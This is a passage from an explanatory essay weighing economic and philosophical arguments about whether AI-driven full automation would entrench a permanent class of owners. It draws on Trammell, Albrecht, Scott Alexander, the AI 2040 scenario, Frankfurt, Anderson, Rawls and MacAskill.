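Small investors can reduce their disadvantage by buying shares in public companies that own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. Banks also help by lending out the deposits of millions of savers, and AI could make it cheaper to value unusual firms and pool small sums.

By June 2026 Trammell was emphasising these limits. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel's interview that month with him and the Google DeepMind economist Alex Imas, Trammell said that private companies still made up well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list their shares before long. He guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier. Imas thought much would depend on whether AI turned out more like electricity,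 which mostly benefited the people and firms that used it, or like social media, whose profits went to the platforms. If rival firms can use openly available models a few months behind the best, an ordinary share fund might capture most of the gains.

If Trammell's later guess is right, the argument for a widening gap depends mainly on saving. The gap could still grow without limit, but owners' initial wealth would matter less and their patience more.

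### Albrecht's hurdle

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital can grow for as long as this view requires. He agrees that AI could make capital and labour substitutes, and that capital's share of income could then rise a great deal, but he disputes the step from there to a share of 100 percent. To reach 100 percent, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, so that human work becomes worthless throughout the economy, or capital must outgrow labour without limit while people still earn something.

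Capital grows only while owners choose to add to it. They need a return that covers depreciation and also rewards them for waiting instead of spending now. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3 to 5 percent a year. If the return falls below the sum of depreciation and this reward, accumulation stops. For capital to grow without limit, the return has to stay above that sum no matter how much capital there already is.

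An elasticity above 1 doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, the return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 35 percent of its starting level:

return = starting return × (0.35 + 0.65/√k)

Here k is how many times larger capital per worker has become. Suppose capital initially earns 12 percent before depreciation, depreciation takes 5 percent, and owners require 3 percent to defer consumption. They accumulate capital until its return before depreciation falls to 8 percent, which happens when k is about 4. Capital's share of income is then a little over half. For capital to keep growing forever, the initial return would have to be above about 23 percent.

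Fast progress also raises the return that investors require. Better machines replace labour more easily, but they also make last year's machines obsolete, and investors have to recover that loss. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year. If investors also require 3 percent as compensation for waiting, the required return would be 33 percent, and the actual return would have to stay above that forever. Limited supplies of land, energy or any other input that machines can't multiply would eventually lower the actual return.

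Albrecht thinks it quite possible that the capital share would rise to 60, 70 or 80 percent and stay there. Rosa might well have a job in such a world. If wages made up 30 percent of all income and everyone earned the same wage, even someone without property would receive 30 percent of the average income and could save some of it. He also argues that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital, which would affect whether redistribution could work.

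### What could still widen under a ceiling

Trammell and Patel have answers to much of this, partly from an essay Trammell wrote three months later, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell 2026). In it, he concedes that wages may never fall to exactly zero, because people may go on paying for human singers and athletes because they are human. But he thinks little would change if wages settled below 5 percent of income, or if most of them went to a few star performers. This doesn't answer Albrecht's case, where workers keep 20 to 40 percent. Trammell and Albrecht disagree about how far the capital share will rise.

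Trammell's condition for unlimited growth is that robots produce new robots faster than old ones wear out. If each robot can build two others in a year of full-time work but spends half its time building, and a tenth of all robots wear out each year, the stock grows by 90 percent a year. Obsolescence is less of an obstacle here than wear, because an outdated robot can still build as many robots as before. But what owners can buy with their gains might grow far more slowly than their stock of robots. Trammell told Patel that if each robot could turn into 100 within a year, the return would be around 10,000 percent when counted in robots, but the price of robots might be falling very fast.

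Trammell and Patel accept that land limits the growth of capital. They presume that the share of income going to natural resources, about 5 percent today, would approach 100 percent if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, though they think that could be a long way off. At that point, scarce land would stop capital from multiplying, but the rent would go to landowners. Workers would gain nothing from it unless they owned land.

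Albrecht's argument is about how income divides between capital and labour. He uses that division as his measure of inequality, which he calls a big simplification. The gap between owners can keep widening even if the total amount of capital has stopped growing.

Suppose some owners will save if capital returns at least 3 percent a year after depreciation, while others need 5 percent. When the return falls to 4 percent, the patient owners keep saving and the impatient ones start to spend their capital. The return settles near 3 percent, and by then the impatient owners have sold or spent nearly everything. This doesn't happen in Albrecht's model, because everyone in it is equally patient.

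The long-run outcome may therefore depend on a small number of unusual people. Most people eventually have enough houses, cars and holidays, and would rather spend than keep accumulating. Trammell thinks a few may never have enough, perhaps because they want to live for thousands of years, spread a religion or create vast numbers of happy artificial minds. These people would save more than everyone else, and once machines can build more machines without workers, just one such saver could in principle drive the capital share to 100 percent.

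Imas doubted that people want wealth in this way. He said great industrialists built libraries because they wanted other people to admire them. Patel replied that they gave their money away because they were going to die. Trammell thought some people had always wanted to accumulate wealth endlessly, but had never taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

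## The view that a ranked but rich society is acceptable

Scott Alexander thinks that even if the gap between owners widened without limit, families who never became owners would be fine. His January 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about the permanent underclass. He expected either annihilation or plenty for everyone, with only a "tiny shoreline" of possibilities in between where oligarchs capture everything. Even in that case, he argued, his readers would live well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so the worst that could happen to them was owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander added that someone who spent the last years before the transition getting rich might end up with a moon 20 percent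 bigger.

Alexander's argument about the moon drew strong reactions. He decided he had got the tone wrong and restated the argument plainly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* (2026).

### Small shares of a very large total

When an economy grows 100-fold, 1 percent of the new total equals all of the old total. Spread that 1 percent evenly over the same population, and everyone can live as well as the average person does now, even if the other 99 percent goes to a few families. In general:

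share to spread evenly = 1 / growth factor

Alexander considered hundredfold growth, which he compared to the Industrial Revolution, and millionfold growth, which might come with settling the solar system. The required share is 1 percent in the first case and 0.0001 percent in the second. By his figures, Americans now redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. He expects the future rich to redistribute the smaller share required, partly because many people making fortunes from AI have shown an interest in giving money away afterwards. People with a little property wouldn't need the help, since $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million after hundredfold growth.

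Laine's calculation, in which 1 percent of American billionaires' wealth comes to $500,000 for each person on Earth, works the same way. Without the 16 doublings, that 1 percent comes to less than $8 per person.

Alexander states the requirement as a share of wealth but gives the present-day figures as shares of income. The difference matters less under full automation than it would now, because nearly all income comes from capital. People who receive 1 percent of all income can spend as much as people who own 1 percent of all capital and spend everything it earns.

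If the whole world shared the 1 percent, everyone would reach today's world average, which is roughly a sixth of the American average. Bringing everyone up to the American average would take about 6 percent. That is still far below the share the American government redistributes now, though almost all of that goes to Americans.

The argument assumes only a little generosity, but that generosity must continue after the rich no longer need anyone's work. It also assumes that people can get through the years before the growth. Alexander accepted that workers in the first industries to automate may suffer badly, that there may be a great many of them, and that this may last longer than their savings. He wouldn't call them a permanent underclass, because their suffering would end. But suppose Rosa had owned $25,000 in shares when the vans replaced her. If she sold $2,500 worth a month to live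 on, they would be gone in ten months, and later growth would not bring them back. The people who lose their jobs first are therefore the most likely to enter full automation with nothing.

Alexander advised having enough savings for that period and not worrying much beyond it. He doubted that going from a six-digit to an eight-digit fortune before the transition would bring much more than pride.

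### What a second planet adds

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in the online discussion of Laine's essay that owning a whole planet is hardly better than owning half of one. Someone who saves half their income today may have to live in a cheap apartment instead of a nice house, and will feel the difference every day. After the transition, the same thrift might get them a whole planet with superintelligent servants instead of half a planet, and Kokotajlo couldn't see much use for the other half.

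Economists call this diminishing returns, and they often describe its strength with a single number, η. If one person has twice as much money as another, an extra dollar is worth 1/2^η as much to the richer one. Now suppose an owner always has 1,000 times Rosa's income, and both incomes grow by the same factor. The difference in their welfare then changes like this:

new difference = old difference × (growth factor)^(1 − η)

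After hundredfold growth, the results are:

| η | Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | Difference in welfare after the growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 100 times as large |
| 1 | Half as much | Unchanged |
| 1.26 | About 42% as much | About 30% of what it was |
| 2 | A quarter as much | 1% of what it was |

Moderate diminishing returns are therefore not enough for Kokotajlo's conclusion. If η is 1, the owner's advantage over Rosa matters just as much when she is a millionaire as when she was poor. It fades with growth only if η is above 1. The economists Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated in 2008 that η is about 1.26, using surveys of happiness and income in more than 50 countries. That favours Kokotajlo's conclusion, although the surveys included nobody rich enough to own a planet.

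His claim also covers only what people buy for their own enjoyment. He agreed that money would remain useful for influencing how society is run or what happens to the galaxies. When a reader pointed out that twice the resources might buy twice as long a life, he conceded that a planet could be worth almost twice as much as half a planet, unless the government guaranteed long lives as a right.

The diminishing returns of wealth are also one of the oldest arguments for redistribution. If an owner would barely notice losing half a planet, taking it from him does him very little harm, and someone with less would benefit from it more than he does. Anyone who defends lasting inequality must therefore also believe that once people have enough, it no longer matters that others have more.

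### Having enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended that belief, which he called the doctrine of sufficiency, in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that it is morally important for each person to have enough money, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more than others.

Frankfurt gave an example in which equality is the wrong aim. Ten people need a medicine, each needs five units to survive, and there are only forty units. If each person got four units, all ten would die, but unequal shares could save eight. Frankfurt thought people who object to inequality are usually troubled that some have too little. He also thought that comparing themselves with others distracts people from working out what they need.

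He used "enough" to mean more than what a person needs to survive. A person has enough money if they are content with what they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be content. They might still be glad of more, but getting it isn't important to them. Rosa, with her good flat, medical care and travel, could well meet this standard.

Alexander's joke about the bigger moon is similar in spirit to Frankfurt's view. Alexander conceded that having a permanently richer neighbour might bother people, even if everyone is richer than today. But he pointed out that people are admired for things other than money. Christians still honour Saint Veronica, who by tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, while the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem at the time has been forgotten.

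In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), the philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims within the doctrine of sufficiency. The positive claim is that it is important for people to have enough, and the negative claim is that inequality among people who all have enough doesn't matter. Hardly anyone in the AI debate rejects the positive claim, but the defence of a ranked society depends on the negative one.

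An example from the philosopher Roger Crisp makes the negative claim attractive. If someone can give fine wine to either the rich or the super-rich, few people feel that the rich have a stronger claim to it because they have less. If Rosa becomes as comfortable as a millionaire is today, her complaint against the owning families may seem no more pressing than a millionaire's complaint against billionaires.

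The galaxies are a harder case because nobody made them and nobody alive has earned them. A person can believe that millionaires have no complaint against billionaires and still see no reason why billionaires should get everything newly discovered. The wine example suggests only that the less rich have no special priority, not that any division would be fine.

State payments, however large, might also fail to give people enough in Frankfurt's sense. City Journal argues that an AI-funded basic income could create the underclass its supporters hope to prevent. In the randomised trials it cites, small cash payments reduce work slightly, and larger programmes have larger effects. American welfare reform, by contrast, sent millions of single mothers to work. City Journal adds that people who already have no job are more prone to drug use and crime, and that state payments can help keep them in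 that life.

Most of this applies to the transition, when people still have jobs to give up. City Journal expects demand for human work to continue, whereas in Rosa's world production loses nothing if she stays at home. Its claim that idleness harms people could still apply there, but its evidence is hard to carry over to her. Addiction or illness can cause joblessness as well as result from it. The people it describes also live on little money among neighbours who work and may look down on them, whereas nobody Rosa knows is expected to work. Retired people with good pensions would be a closer comparison, although most of them have a career to look back on.

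### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed description of how a society could become rich enough for all this while keeping its ranks. Kokotajlo is one of its six authors. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation and its effects as predictions, so the inequality at the end is at least partly a forecast of what would happen even if governments took the advice.

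In the Plan A scenario, the economy is roughly doubling every year by the mid-2030s and only 8 percent of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend". It starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the collapse in most prices, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario. Because those prices fall so far, the plan ties the dividend to the production of computing power. World output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, according to a footnote in the scenario, and the AI Futures Project expects the dividend to increase the average person's real wealth by as much.

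The first payment would be the hardest, because voters would have to approve it before most of the growth had arrived. Giving about 340 million Americans $25,000 each would cost $8.5 trillion a year, which is more than a quarter of what the American economy produces now and about as much as the government already redistributes. In the scenario, voters approve the payment with help from trustworthy AI forecasters, who show them what would happen otherwise. But the scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, so although it helps work out what a generous country could afford, it is not evidence that America would be generous.

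### Dividing the galaxies

The epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover events after 2040. Alexander explained that the project kept this material out of the main text because policymakers in Washington might be put off by a discussion of which kind of auction should allocate galaxies.

The LessWrong reply *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* describes a scenario in which claims to cosmic resources are distributed broadly and holders can then sell them, including for assets on Earth. People who were rich before AGI have the most to offer, so they buy other people's galaxies and end up with permanent rights to most of space. The rest become an underclass, though a rich one by 2026 standards.

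Astronomers' estimates imply that about 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so equal shares would give each of 8 billion people two or three. On one rough estimate, an average galaxy might sell for whatever $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today will have grown to by the time of the sale. An owner might be happy to sell at that price, because a distant galaxy would be no use to her for millions of years and she could have a house by the sea now. A more patient buyer would value the galaxy more than the house. Both would be better off by their own standards, and nobody would have been forced or cheated. But after billions of such sales, a small number of patient, wealthy people would own most of the galaxies within reach.

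This story depends on money keeping its value through the transition. One commenter on the post *On Owning Galaxies*, which doubts that property would survive, explained how it might. The people who run AI companies and make policy are rich and have a stake in the present order. If they ask well-behaved superintelligent AI how to preserve civilisation and follow its advice, the new economy could grow out of the old one without a break.

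The plan includes some limits. The epilogue has a set of universal rights, and the supplement discusses how hard it is to define torture and slavery precisely. The supplement suggests that people might have to wait before selling their claims, although it describes this as somewhat paternalistic. Another suggestion is to release the resources in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. The epilogue mentions a plan to give 10 percent to people who behaved altruistically.

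The paper also gives a practical reason for settling such matters in advance. If people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves itself) competing for power instead of cooperating to make it safe. The LessWrong critic answered that tradable claims create the same problem, since people who know that money will buy galaxies have a strong reason to amass money first. Both sides agree that massive redistribution of existing wealth is politically infeasible.

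More broadly, the AI Futures Project asks critics to judge its plan against other actual plans instead of "some hazy but pleasant fantasy". It expects an uncontrolled race to end in human extinction or in a tiny group, perhaps one person, controlling the world's only superintelligent AI. Even the LessWrong critic placed the scenario between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well things might go.

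That is a strong argument for the plan as a whole, but it gives much less support to the sale of galaxies. The agreement with China, the slower development of AI and the dividend would all work just as well under a different rule for dividing space. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post on the Alignment Forum objected that if superintelligent AI can work out exactly what counts as torture and slavery, it can probably solve most other important philosophical problems with slightly more time. In that case, it would make sense to wait for its view on fair shares before making any shares permanent.

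### Rich and poor on separate worlds

Ranks may be easier to bear if people in different ranks never meet. Alexander explored this in his January 2025 reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten. The world has about 3,000 billionaires and the Milky Way about 400 billion stars, or more than 100 million stars per billionaire. Alexander thought most of the possible outcomes were benign.

In one version, the rich move to a luxurious planet of their own, and people on basic incomes live on planets with others like them. By the year 10,000, the average person has never met anyone much richer or poorer, and would need a long starship journey to do so. In another, each plutocrat becomes the immortal god-king of a different world. The god-kings compete for subjects by offering better living conditions, and people who like none of them can stay on Earth or pool their resources and settle elsewhere.

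The rich might instead leave everyone else behind on Earth. Three thousand people would be too few to fill a galaxy, so they would need colonists, perhaps their own descendants or people they had designed. Alexander expected them to treat these colonists well and to have no reason to make some richer than others. After a few thousand years, the colonists would vastly outnumber the people on Earth, so the Gini coefficient would probably be very low.

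He also imagined people moving into virtual worlds. A basic income might buy enough computing power for the poor to live in a simulation without any rich people, or for each of them to live in one where they were the richest person. The actual rich would live in their own gated simulation and compliment each other on their wealth.

Separation could spare Rosa's descendants much envy, but it would not raise their rank. The low Gini in the colonisation story is misleading on this point. If 8 billion people on Earth have no income and 992 billion colonists have equal incomes, the Gini is 0.008, far lower than in any country today, because the people without income are only 0.8 percent of the population. Competition between god-kings protects their subjects only if the subjects can leave, which requires a ship and a destination.

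Distance would also make it harder to collect the money that the poor live on. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out that governments now pay for public goods through compulsory taxes, which would be difficult to collect in a galaxy without a common authority. The AI 2040 supplement mentions in passing that a condition on every colonisation probe could help enforce property rights, and Forethought develops this into a proposal for superintelligent surveillance on board. A system that could protect an owner's claim to a distant galaxy could presumably also collect a tax on it for Rosa's descendants, but someone would have to build that in before the probes left.

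## The view that permanent ranks are themselves a catastrophe

People who regard permanent ranks as a catastrophe can agree that Rosa's descendants would be rich. They object that these descendants would die much sooner than the owners, that they would live at the owners' mercy, that society would stop changing, or that a few people would decide what happens to the galaxies according to their own values. Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the others. Only some of them concern a loss that could compare with extinction.

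### Years of life

The July 2026 reply to AI 2040 is about lifespans more than luxuries. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If medicine defeats ageing and disease, and minds can run on computers, energy may set the limit on how long a person can live. The owner of a thousand galaxies could then live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Both would live extremely long lives, but the poorer one would die much sooner because of who happened to be rich in the decade when AGI arrived.

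Kokotajlo's point that half a planet is nearly as good as a whole one doesn't answer this, because it concerns how much a person can enjoy at one time. Let E be someone's total stock of usable energy, c the amount they use each year, and u(c) how good a year is at that level of use:

lifespan = E / c

lifetime welfare = (E / c) × u(c)

With very little energy, a year isn't worth living, and beyond a certain point extra energy adds little. The level that gives the most welfare per unit of energy is somewhere in between. Two people with the same needs should choose that level however rich they are, so someone with a thousand times the energy gets a thousand times as many equally good years. The estimate of 1.26 for η came from people's yearly incomes and has no bearing on what an extra year is worth.

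This argument only holds if the millionth year of life is worth as much as the first. Someone who has done everything they care about after 10,000 years would gain little from more. The argument also assumes that people die because their energy runs out. Suppose instead that everyone has a one-in-a-million chance each year of a fatal accident, and money can't reduce it. A person with energy for a million years can then expect to live about 630,000 years, and a person with energy for a billion years can expect about a million. A thousand times as much energy gives only about 1.6 times the lifespan. If owners can protect themselves with backup copies of their minds, much of the thousandfold gap in lifespan returns.

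If everyone starts with an equal share of space, the gap also depends on many people selling their shares. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that they would. If each person received about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small part of the property for sale. Prices could fall, but then many people might keep their galaxies, perhaps hoping that new life there would worship them.

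If a thousandfold gap in lifespan did arise, it would still be gravely unfair. The critic compares it to poverty in rich countries today, where famine no longer kills people but homelessness and untreated illness still do. The gap would less clearly be a loss to humanity as a whole, because when someone sells a galaxy, the years of life it could support pass to the buyer and the total stays the same.

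### Living at the owners' mercy

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised theories that treat equality as compensation for bad luck. She pointed out that egalitarian movements have instead mostly fought social orders in which some people count as superior and may command, exclude or despise the rest. She defines equality as a relationship in which nobody lives at the mercy of another person's will.

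Anderson cares about unequal wealth mainly because of how it affects such relationships. Once everyone has enough to function as an equal citizen, she finds further gaps in income less troubling in themselves. How large a gap is acceptable depends partly on how easily the rich can turn money into status or influence over elections. Frankfurt also holds that people need only have enough, but Anderson defines enough by equal standing, so Rosa could be content with her flat and still lack what she needs to stand as an equal.

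Suppose the owning families pay Rosa's income and can stop whenever they like. Now suppose a constitution guarantees it, and her vote counts as much as an owner's when people amend that constitution. Her flat and income are the same in both cases, but in the first she lives at the owners' mercy, even if they never miss a payment. Laine feared something similar in the later review of his essay. Adam Smith could rely on the self-interest of the butcher and the baker for his dinner, but after full automation most people would depend on the benevolence of the state or of AI plutocrats.

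Keeping money separate from power could be harder after transformative AI than it is now. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that the people who spend most on computing power will have greater cognitive abilities available to them than anyone else. A rich person today can hire a better lawyer than a poor person can, but both lawyers are human. After transformative AI, the rich person might bring vastly more intelligence than the poor person could to every lawsuit, election campaign and negotiation.

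Anderson's theory doesn't fit Rosa's world perfectly, because Anderson based part of what people owe one another on shared production. Executives can make deals only because other people answer their telephones, and miners do dangerous work for everyone who uses metal, so none of them can claim to have earned their share alone. Anderson also thought unemployment insurance was a poor substitute for work, and denied that citizens owe one another the freedom to live as beach bums.

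Under full automation, the owners could truthfully tell Rosa that they don't need her work. In Anderson's view, she would still have a claim as a citizen, because members of a democratic state owe one another the conditions of freedom. Rosa might also raise children or look after relatives, which Anderson counts as a contribution even when it is unpaid. The owners would also have little basis for looking down on her for not working, since they would not be working either.

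Whether one rank can dominate another it never meets depends on what connects them. An essay published by the American Social Science Research Council separates hierarchies of command, esteem and standing. In a hierarchy of standing, third parties consider the interests of superiors and give those of inferiors much less weight or none. If the owners moved to distant planets, as in Alexander's stories, they might give Rosa's descendants no orders and never have a chance to sneer at them. The hierarchy of standing could still remain, because it doesn't require contact between the two groups.

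Forethought's proposal to put a superintelligent nightwatchman on every colonising probe is an example of how distance could end contempt without ending domination. No one in a colony could overpower the nightwatchman, but a vote could change the rules it enforces. If every person had one vote, Rosa's descendants would count as much as the owners. If votes were allocated by how many galaxies each person owned, owners they had never met could outvote them on everything, including whether their income continued.

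### Inequality that no longer serves a purpose

The philosopher John Rawls offered a stricter test in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle, as Anderson summarises it, forbids all income inequalities that don't improve the incomes of the worst off. The usual defence of high incomes can pass this test. Two people who share everything equally might produce 100 and get 50 each. If higher pay makes the more productive one work harder, they might produce 150, with 90 for him and 60 for the other. The principle allows this because the poorer person gets 60 instead of 50.

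Now suppose machines produce 10,000 whatever either person does. If one gets 9,000 and the other 1,000, the inequality costs the poorer person 4,000, and she gains nothing from it. She is much richer than she was with 60, and Frankfurt might say she has enough. Rawls's principle would still forbid the gap, because an equal split would leave her better off.

Some incentives could still matter after full automation. Growth depends on saving, and if heavy taxes led owners to consume their capital, Rosa might end up poorer. The principle would then allow some inequality, unless a public fund could save just as well. It might also allow large fortunes during the transition if the prospect of getting rich led people to build safer or more useful AI, but that would not justify their great-grandchildren keeping the fortunes.

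Anderson rejects the principle as too demanding, since it could require people just above the bottom to make considerable sacrifices for tiny gains to those at the bottom. That objection is weaker in Rosa's world, where most of the sacrifice would fall on families who would barely notice it.

The difference principle gives strong reason to think Rosa's society would be unjust. But a later government could correct this kind of injustice by changing taxes, so showing that the society would be a catastrophe requires a further argument.

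### Nobody left who can challenge the top

Schmidt and Juijn point out in *Economic inequality and the long-term future* that arguments against inequality often cover only its effects at one moment and leave out its consequences over time. Laine's case against fixed ranks is almost entirely about such consequences.

In his later review, Laine argued that cultural, social and moral progress often happens because someone from below challenges whoever is on top, which requires that the challenger have a real chance of winning. He also described a slower kind of decay, in which people get better at exploiting the quirks of what a social order rewards the longer that order lasts. In the past, a society that decayed too far eventually collapsed, and invaders brought new rules. If AI keeps the economy running and the rulers secure, the collapse may never come, and the culture can keep getting worse.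 Laine admitted that he had no general theory of why this mattered so much to him.

Some history supports him. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, attributes much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty to groups that stood up for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. Strikes work because someone needs the strikers' labour, so they would stop working under full automation. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. If so, the trend might not continue once human labour had no economic value.

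But in some of their examples, the pressure came from powerful outsiders rather than challengers from below. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American federal government, and many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. The victims of other wrongs can't challenge anyone. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise. Future people might design digital minds that never complain about servitude. So an open society could go on committing terrible wrongs, and a rigid one might stop them if its rulers happened to care.

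A culture can still change when fortunes are fixed. On the Alignment Forum, a defender of *AI 2040 Plan A* thought dogmatic settlers in space were unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. Another commenter answered that a believer could tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, and that the practice could spread as people competed to prove their devotion. This could happen even if wealth were perfectly equal, so whether a culture stagnates may depend more on the technology for preserving beliefs than on how property is distributed.

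Laine's argument is strongest when the people at the top can also block reform. If Rosa's neighbours can still win elections and change the law, they still have the kind of challenge he values. A good society might also want to make some things permanent, such as a ban on torture. The blogger transkatgirl, in *AGI inequality is an existential threat*, takes the more extreme view that "total stasis is a form of death". That seems too strong for a world where billions of people still fall in love, make music and argue with their neighbours.

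### What the owners would do with the galaxies

A society can last for billions of years, treat everyone kindly and still achieve only a tiny fraction of what it could have. In the 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill treats this as a problem comparable in importance to extinction. He distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding catastrophes that leave the future with roughly no value, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if humanity survives.

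Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives an example with numbers close to MacAskill's own views. Let S be the chance of survival and F the value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve:

gain from making survival certain = (1 − S) × F

gain from making a surviving future as good as possible = S × (1 − F)

Suppose the chance of survival (S) is 80 percent, and the expected value of the future if we survive (F) is 10 percent of the best possible. Raising S to 100 percent would then gain 2 percent of the best possible value, while raising F to 100 percent would gain 72 percent, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing the whole risk of extinction. These figures compare only the size of the two problems, and MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably harder to improve.

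F can be this low even in a future that most people would call utopia, such as a society like today's without its worst flaws and with plenty of everything they want. MacAskill thinks the gap in value between that society and the best feasible futures could be far larger than the gap between the present and that society. If he is right, what people do with the galaxies matters enormously. A permanent class of owners would make most of those decisions.

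Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the future would turn out well under a global dictator. According to Forethought, many readers of early drafts expected that it would, because the dictator would ask superintelligent advisers what was truly valuable and then do it. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. With much greater power, even small differences in values would lead to very different worlds, such as one built for the most intense pleasure and one built to satisfy people's preferences. A dictator may also have no interest in what the advisers conclude.

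Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade between people with different values offers a better chance. Suppose one owner wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't care where, while another wants the nearest galaxies left wild. They can trade galaxies so that both get most of what they want. After working through these arguments, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10 percent of the best possible. MacAskill's earlier estimate was below 1 percent.

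The possibility of trade is a reason to worry about a small owning class. Suppose one person in a hundred wants what is truly valuable, and chance decides who becomes an owner. With ten equal owners, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one of them is such a person. With a thousand, it is almost certain. In both cases, these people would own 1 percent of the galaxies on average. Without trade, concentrated ownership would therefore make the future more uncertain but no worse on average. With trade, owning even 1 percent of the galaxies might let such people achieve a great deal, but a group of ten owners would usually include none of them.

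If Trammell is right about saving, unusually patient people would end up owning the galaxies, so ownership would not really be random. But patience does not make a person's values good or bad.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that dividing the universe into equal shares would give large parts of it to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender of the plan replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values would control the future, and that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than religious war.

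### Which ranked societies would qualify

Because Bostrom's definition requires a loss that is both permanent and drastic, it excludes many ranked societies, including some terrible ones:

| Society | Could later generations undo it? | Would most potential be lost? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few families own nearly everything, but everyone votes and can tax them | Yes | No | No |
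| A cruel dynasty rules for 500 years and then falls | Yes | No | No |
| Ranks are permanent, but owners only have better houses and beaches | No | No | No |
| Owners live 1,000 times as long as others, forever | No | Only if unfairness itself destroys most of the value | Disputed |
| A few owners permanently use most galaxies for things of little worth | No | Yes | Yes |
| A small group permanently rules everyone else by terror | No | Yes | Yes |

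Rosa's society is close to the first one if her vote has real power. As long as voters can tax the owners, the class order might be unjust, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. If the owners controlled the law as well as the machines, whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on how they used that control.

People who put freedom from other people's power above everything else would judge the third society more harshly if the owners also ruled. The blogger transkatgirl goes further and refuses to count a small elite that betrayed everyone else and conquered the universe as "humanity". On that definition, humanity would have lost its future even if the elite used the galaxies superbly. But this conclusion depends on redefining "humanity", and people who think the elite's lives have value have no reason to accept the new definition.

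MacAskill's low estimate of F creates a problem for the definition of existential catastrophe. If losing 90 percent of the best possible value counts as an existential catastrophe, then an equal, democratic and happy society that settled permanently for an ordinary utopia would be one too. The cause would be a lack of ambition or moral insight rather than class. People who reserve the term for futures with almost no value would exclude that utopia, along with many permanently ranked societies.

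It may also be hard to tell in advance what is permanent. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed to divide the Americas between them. They had no maps of the region, and people did not yet agree that Columbus had found a new continent. *Carving up the future* uses this as a warning about hasty decisions on space. Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of the division, but neither Spain nor Portugal still rules the lands it claimed. The agreement had lasting effects without permanently settling who held power.

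Machines that enforce a property rule perfectly could make a division last much longer. Forethought acknowledges that its nightwatchmen could close off moral and social progress if people gave them a bad code that was too hard to change. For similar reasons, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space, preventing autocracy after AGI and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. None of these measures would distribute wealth more equally, but each could keep an unequal society out of the bottom half of the table.

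### Preferring an outcome without accepting it

The critic of the AI 2040 epilogue prefers the future it describes to almost any other, even with its inequality, but refuses to call it acceptable. Someone can be glad to avoid a worse future and still ask whether the inequality in this one could have been avoided.

The critic also worries about how the idea would spread. People shorten political arguments as they repeat them, so "a permanent underclass is tolerable as long as everyone in it is rich" could easily become "a permanent underclass is tolerable." Policymakers read these scenarios, so describing an outcome as tolerable may make it more likely.

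Expecting ranks to become permanent could also encourage recklessness now. Suppose the head of an AI company will own 1,000 galaxies if her company wins the race and one galaxy if it loses. Skipping a safety test would raise her chance of winning from 10 to 15 percent, but also raise the risk of human extinction from 5 to 10 percent. If she only wants as many galaxies as possible, she should skip the test, because that raises her expected number from about 96 to 136. If everyone would get 2.5 galaxies whoever won, skipping the test would lower her expected number from about 2.38 to 2.25.

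Her decision depends on how much she values the extra galaxies. If 1,000 are worth only twice as much to her as one, she does slightly better by running the test. So if owners come to believe that each additional galaxy would let them live longer, they have a stronger reason to risk everyone else's lives.

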